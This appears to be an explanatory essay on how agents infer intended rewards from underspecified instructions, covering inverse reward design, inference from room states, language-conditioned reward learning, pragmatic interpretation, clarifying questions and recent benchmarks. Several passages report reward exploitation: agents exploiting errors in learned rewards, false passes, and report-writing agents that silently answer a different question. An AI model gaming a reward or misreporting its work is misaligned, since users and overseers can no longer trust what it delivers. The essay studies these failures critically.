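Designers usually have particular scenes in mind when they write a reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this to work out how far an agent should trust that reward. They assume that a designer tends to state a reward that would produce good behaviour in the training scenes, as judged by the designer's true reward. The stated reward is therefore weak evidence about anything those scenes did not contain.

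Let V(r̃, r) be the average amount of true reward r that an agent would earn in the training scenes by following the stated reward r̃. The model of the designer is

P(r̃ | r) = exp(β V(r̃, r)) / Z(r)

where β describes how reliably the designer picks a good reward, and Z(r) adds up exp(β V) over every reward the designer could have stated. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

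P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r) · exp(β V(r̃, r)) / Z(r)

Here P(r) is the probability of r before the agent sees the stated reward.

Suppose "pick up a red object" could reflect two intentions, equally likely at first. Either the vase doesn't matter, or breaking it costs 0.5. The designer can state BabyAI's payout with or without that penalty. If every training room has a vase on the short route, the values of V are:

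| Stated reward | What the agent does in training | V if the vase doesn't matter | V if the vase matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout alone | Takes the direct route and breaks the vase | 0.8875 | 0.3875 |
| Payout minus 0.5 for a broken vase | Takes the detour | 0.83125 | 0.83125 |

With β = 10, the designer states the payout alone with probability 0.64 if the vase doesn't matter, but only 0.012 if it does. Seeing this reward should therefore lower the probability that the vase matters from 50% to about 2%. If the training rooms had no vases, both rewards would produce the same behaviour, and the designer would be equally likely to state either. The probability would then stay at 50% after seeing the same reward.

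When the agent later meets a vase, if it maximizes average reward, it takes the detour whenever the probability that the vase matters exceeds 11.25%, because the direct route gains 0.05625 but loses 0.5 if the vase matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious agent, which samples possible true rewards and chooses the route with the best worst-case score. In this example, that route is the detour.

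"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, target tiles and lava. The training map had no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test map. In the hardest versions, the agent had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each tile, and the designer had fitted the reward to examples of the other three terrains. The reward's value for lava was therefore arbitrary. Agents that inferred the true reward crossed lava less often than agents that took the stated reward literally. Both did worse when a program first classified each tile as one of the known terrains, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

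Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would make their agent avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The caution can also discard information in the designer's words. If the only red object in training was always the only ball, the formula cannot distinguish "carrying something red" from "carrying a ball", even though the designer wrote "red". In a room with a red key and a blue ball, each object then has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to lift either. The word "red" gets its normal weight only if someone builds that weight into P(r).

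The calculation also requires a list of possible true rewards. If none of them includes the vase, inference cannot protect it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the agent must also know which rewards the designer could have stated and what behaviour each would have produced. The designer can provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several scenes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward, so a penalty written for a room with a vase can inform the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

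### Evidence in the state of the room

The state of a room may show what the people who use it want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that starts work in a room where a person has already been active. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of the room, the person has probably been walking around it, which suggests that they want it intact.

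Their method scores a possible true reward θ by how likely it makes the state s₀ in which the robot finds the room:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(run | θ) over all the person's possible runs that end in s₀

The model assumes that the person usually, but not always, chooses actions that serve θ. The method looks for the θ that best explains s₀ and adds it to λ times the stated reward. The robot then plans with the total.

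The evidence comes from trips across the room that could have broken the vase. To use invented numbers, suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on 60% of trips, and someone who cares would break it on 2%. The robot begins by thinking the two equally likely. If the vase has survived one trip, the probability that the person doesn't care falls to 29%, and after five trips it is about 1%. If the person never had a reason to cross the room, the probability stays at 50%.

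Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability, the side-effect penalty that counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

| Situation | Stated reward alone | With relative reachability | With preferences inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the way to a door | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it | Breaks something | Avoids damage | Avoids damage |
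| Apples on trees and in a basket, with no stated reward | Does not harvest reliably | Does not harvest | Harvests apples |
| A train that needs a battery, with a reward only for reaching a door | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Supplies the battery |
| A vase far from the person's usual route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The battery result shows the clearest advantage over a general penalty. Relative reachability discourages using a battery because doing so is irreversible, but the missing battery and the running train together suggest that the person wanted to use it. In the last row, the person never crossed the room. The robot did avoid that vase when it did not know where the person had started, because some possible starting points would have taken the person past it.

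The researchers gave these robots an exact model of their environments and listed the number of broken vases as a feature that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both requirements by learning the relevant features and a model that reconstructs earlier actions. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, this method reproduced a skill from a single state. But that state came from a policy already optimal for the skill, and an ordinary room is much noisier evidence of what its owner wants.

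### Learning a reward from language and demonstrations

A demonstration gives more detail than a room because it shows the route as well as the result. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from such examples. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) extends it to instructions with a method called LC-RL, in which a neural network takes an instruction and a view of the scene and returns a reward. The method assumes that the demonstrator chooses a run with probability proportional to exp(total reward). Each update raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the best policy for the current reward, and lowers it where that policy goes more often.

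The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with instructions such as "go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bed". The method used ten demonstrations per training task. The success rates were:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
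| Network fitted directly to the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

A reward transfers better than a copied policy because the agent can plan a new route in each house. The figures for the two learned rewards in the lower rows come from an exact planner with a complete model of the house, whereas AGILE learned by trial and error. When an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm used LC-RL's reward in new houses, it succeeded 8.0% of the time. Extra guidance computed from a model of the house raised this to 14.9%. The same guidance raised success with the network fitted to the true reward from 9.2% to 57.5%, so sparse rewards explain only part of LC-RL's difficulty. Fu and colleagues suggest that small errors in LC-RL's reward mislead an agent that has not yet found the large reward at the goal.

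One common error was a false pass, in which the network rewarded the agent for reaching the destination even though it had not put the object down. The demonstrations had always included putting the object down, but the network had not learned to require it.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to tell the reward network what matters. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Training then minimizes

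loss = how badly the reward explains the demonstrations + λ · how much the reward changes when irrelevant numbers change

This can resolve the ambiguity in the red ball example. Demonstrations with red balls determine only the total value of "red" and "ball", not how it is divided between them. If the language model marks shape as irrelevant, the added term pushes the value of "ball" towards zero and leaves the value on "red".

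LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations for similar performance. Deleting the numbers that the language model marked irrelevant worked less well, because the model sometimes marked a relevant number by mistake and the network could not recover it. The added term lets the network keep using that number if the demonstrations strongly support it.

The method can also fill in words missing from an instruction. Given only "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm made a detour around the laptop, the model can rewrite the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". The correct reading was among its answers 76.4% of the time. The test was fairly easy, since each instruction concerned a preference for being near or far from one of three objects.

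Hwang and colleagues also tested the rewards on demonstrations with a real robot. When they used each reward to pick the best of a set of recorded runs, the shortfall in true reward from the ideal choice was 44.8% smaller than with LC-RL. They did not train an agent to maximize the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would find ways to exploit it.

The mask could even make some omissions worse. If an instruction doesn't mention the vase, the language model may mark it as irrelevant, and training will then make the reward less sensitive to the vase even if every demonstrator walked around it.

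### Why the speaker chose these words

A listener can learn from the sentences a speaker could have used but didn't, which linguists call *pragmatic* interpretation. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because someone who meant all would normally have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their designer to such a speaker. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalizes the idea by treating many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options. It also interprets the state of a room as a choice among the states in which people could have left it.

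For a sentence, the calculation is

P(intention | sentence) ∝ P(sentence | intention) · P(intention)

Suppose a room holds a red ball and a red key, and a speaker is equally likely to want the ball, want the key or accept either. A speaker who wants a particular object names it 90% of the time and says "a red object" 10% of the time. One who would accept either says "a red object" 90% of the time. After hearing "pick up a red object", the listener should put the probability that the speaker would accept either at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%. If speakers who want a particular object say "a red object" half the time instead, this drops to 47%. The result depends heavily on the model of the speaker, which the listener usually has to guess.

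*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) applies this reasoning to routes. If an instruction could describe either a short path or a longer one that ends at a sofa, the paper's listener model chooses the short path, because a speaker would probably have described the longer one as "go to the sofa". This reasoning improved the model's accuracy in most of the tested domains, by up to 10%.

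Pragmatic reasoning can also make a listener perform worse. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared literal and pragmatic listeners on 2,772 sentences from an experiment with people. On the 1,203 instructions, pragmatic interpretation raised the average reward by 0.423, because the listener could infer a general preference from a particular request. On the 1,569 descriptions, it lowered the average reward by 0.067, and the listener sometimes drew conclusions that contradicted the description's literal meaning.

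What a speaker leaves out is harder to interpret than what they say. A speaker might not mention the vase because they don't care about it or because they think its importance is obvious, so a listener who infers from the omission that it doesn't matter may be wrong. The model of the speaker must therefore include what the speaker takes for granted, which is much of what the designer was trying to find out.

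The speaker's actions can help show what an instruction meant. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that watches a person act while listening to them. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say the sentence under each possible goal, and a planner estimates how likely they would be to act as they did. Together, these estimates identified goals much more accurately than GPT-4V or a system that followed instructions literally. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) notes that a full model would have to cover each partner's beliefs about the shared goal, and speakers who choose their words according to what a listener will infer.

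### Looking and asking before acting

An agent that remains uncertain can collect more evidence. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes CLUE, a system for a four-legged robot with an arm. When told to find the barrel with hazardous contents, the robot ruled out one object that only looked like a barrel on its map, pulled tarpaulins off two real barrels and read the signs underneath.

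The researchers define success by a set of goal states that the robot doesn't know. Declaring the task finished earns +1 in a goal state and −1 in any other, while all other actions earn 0. If the robot is right with probability p, declaring success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the robot should keep looking, or give up, while p is below one half. The researchers used this reward to define the problem but did not train the robot on it. A pre-trained language model, GPT-5.1, chose the actions and kept a written list of what it had confirmed, ruled out and still needed to check.

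The robot attempted 15 tasks once each. CLUE succeeded on 13, a version with step-by-step instructions on 14, and a version that planned from its map without checking on 3. Looking around helped a lot when the missing information was somewhere in the building, but less when the robot had to work out what the person had in mind. Asked for "something to carry my robot outside", CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart.

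For that kind of uncertainty the agent may need to ask, but a final-state check can teach it not to. Suppose the person wants the red ball, a red key is equally close, and the agent cannot tell which one the person means. Reaching either object takes 6 steps, asking takes 5 more, and lifting the wrong object ends the episode with no reward:

| | Check requires the red ball | Check accepts anything red |
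|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With the looser check, asking a question only uses up steps, so training would discourage it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, makes a related point about evaluation. A single success score can rank an agent that finishes the task while breaking a constraint above one that rightly asks for clarification and leaves the task unfinished.

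People can also correct an agent after it has started. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained a simulated robot on instructions such as "grasp the cube" when there were two cubes on the table. If the robot went for the wrong one, a program added a correction such as "actually, the green". The robot learned to use these corrections, although pushing tasks with three objects took millions of steps. Correction works well when a mistake is easy to undo, but it comes too late if the agent has already done permanent damage, such as breaking a vase.

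### How much current systems work out for themselves

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether language-model agents meet requirements that users would expect but don't state. In one of their 205 scenarios, a user asks an agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can share a podcast, with one earbud each. The agent should also switch the phone to mono, so both hear the full sound, and centre the audio balance, which is set far to the right. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to restart it.

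All 16 models failed more than half the scenarios. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them, compared with 39.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Partial success was much more common. GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, but GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%.

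Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely, so the absolute rates don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests. The agents also could not ask questions, and the requirements reflect what the researchers thought users would expect. The failures are still informative, because the agents could have found the relevant facts. In 156 partly successful runs, common mistakes were not looking at the surrounding settings, turning on a feature without the other settings it needed, and changing a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

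All 16 models predate February 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Tests from October 2026 found related weaknesses, but they used different tasks and can't show how much the scores would have changed. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave seven leading phone agents a record of the user's past activity and a simulated user who answered questions. The agents had particular trouble with information they could get only by asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three agents that search for sources and write reports. When a request lacked details, the agents could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without telling the user that anything was missing.

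Robots have a further difficulty, because people leave out more as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instructions they would give another person. The resulting 750 instructions changed with the number of separate manipulations in the task:

| | One manipulation | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
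| Actions, objects and destinations mentioned in some form | 95% | 74% |
| Actions, objects and destinations stated directly | 89% | 27% |
| Manipulations described separately, as a share of those required | 100% | 21% |

Xu and Wu then varied the instructions for 120 simulated tasks and tested three robot policies. The strongest, π₀.₅, succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction was fully explicit. Its success rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points when the instruction described an object by its place in the scene instead of naming it, and by 4.5 when it described the desired result instead of the action. The rate fell by 11.1 points when the instruction left out objects or destinations, and by 15.2 when it stated only a general wish, such as "I want to clear the table". Describing several objects as a group, which people do more often in longer tasks, lowered the success rate by 10.4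 points on the tasks that allowed this.

Some of these failures would remain even if a system worked out the intended task perfectly. Even with complete instructions, the policies did better when they received one command at a time, and better still when the arm returned to its starting position between commands.

### When the guess overrides the words

Someone who gives a surprising instruction may mean it literally. Suppose a person asks a robot to smash a vase for a film scene, in a building where every other intact vase is evidence that people don't want vases broken. In the method of Shah and colleagues, the robot maximizes the reward inferred from such evidence plus λ times the stated reward. If the inferred penalty for a broken vase is 2 and the stated reward for smashing it is 1, the robot obeys only if λ is greater than 2.

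Shah and colleagues expect a reward inferred from the room to conflict with instructions, because the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually asks for a change. They also warn that a robot might carry out a task it has inferred, such as picking apples, instead of the one it was given. They suggest separating the frame conditions (what should stay unchanged) from the tasks that people were doing, or having the robot report the conflict and ask what to do.

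A designer could also restrict the inference to runs that satisfy the literal goal condition. The agent could then take the detour around the vase, but could not decide that the person wanted a blue box. This would protect people who mean what they say, but the agent could not correct for someone misspeaking. In one of Röder and Eppe's examples, an operator says "reach the red cube" but means the green one, so the literal condition excludes the only correct action.

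### Rewarding a good guess

An inferred reward is a new proxy, and an agent trained on it can exploit its errors, as with any learned check. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written requirements about how to do a task into extra rewards, and adds these to an existing reward for completing the task. This saves the designer from programming every requirement by hand, but if the language model misreads a requirement, the agent trains on the misreading. The measure of whether the agent met the requirements is available only for evaluation.

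To reward an agent for correctly guessing the intended task, the training program needs access to the right answer. Röder and Eppe could train their robot to use corrections because the program that issued them had access to which cube was the goal, and the reward was still a programmed condition on the state. Other designers could do the same by specifying the intended task fully, hiding part of it from the agent, and rewarding it only if it works out the hidden part or asks about it. Someone would still have to write complete conditions for the training tasks, though not for every later request.

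What the agent learned would depend on whether the hidden parts resembled what people really leave unsaid. The instructions Xu and Wu collected for simple manipulation tasks show which actions, objects and destinations people omit, but not which side effects they assume a listener will avoid.
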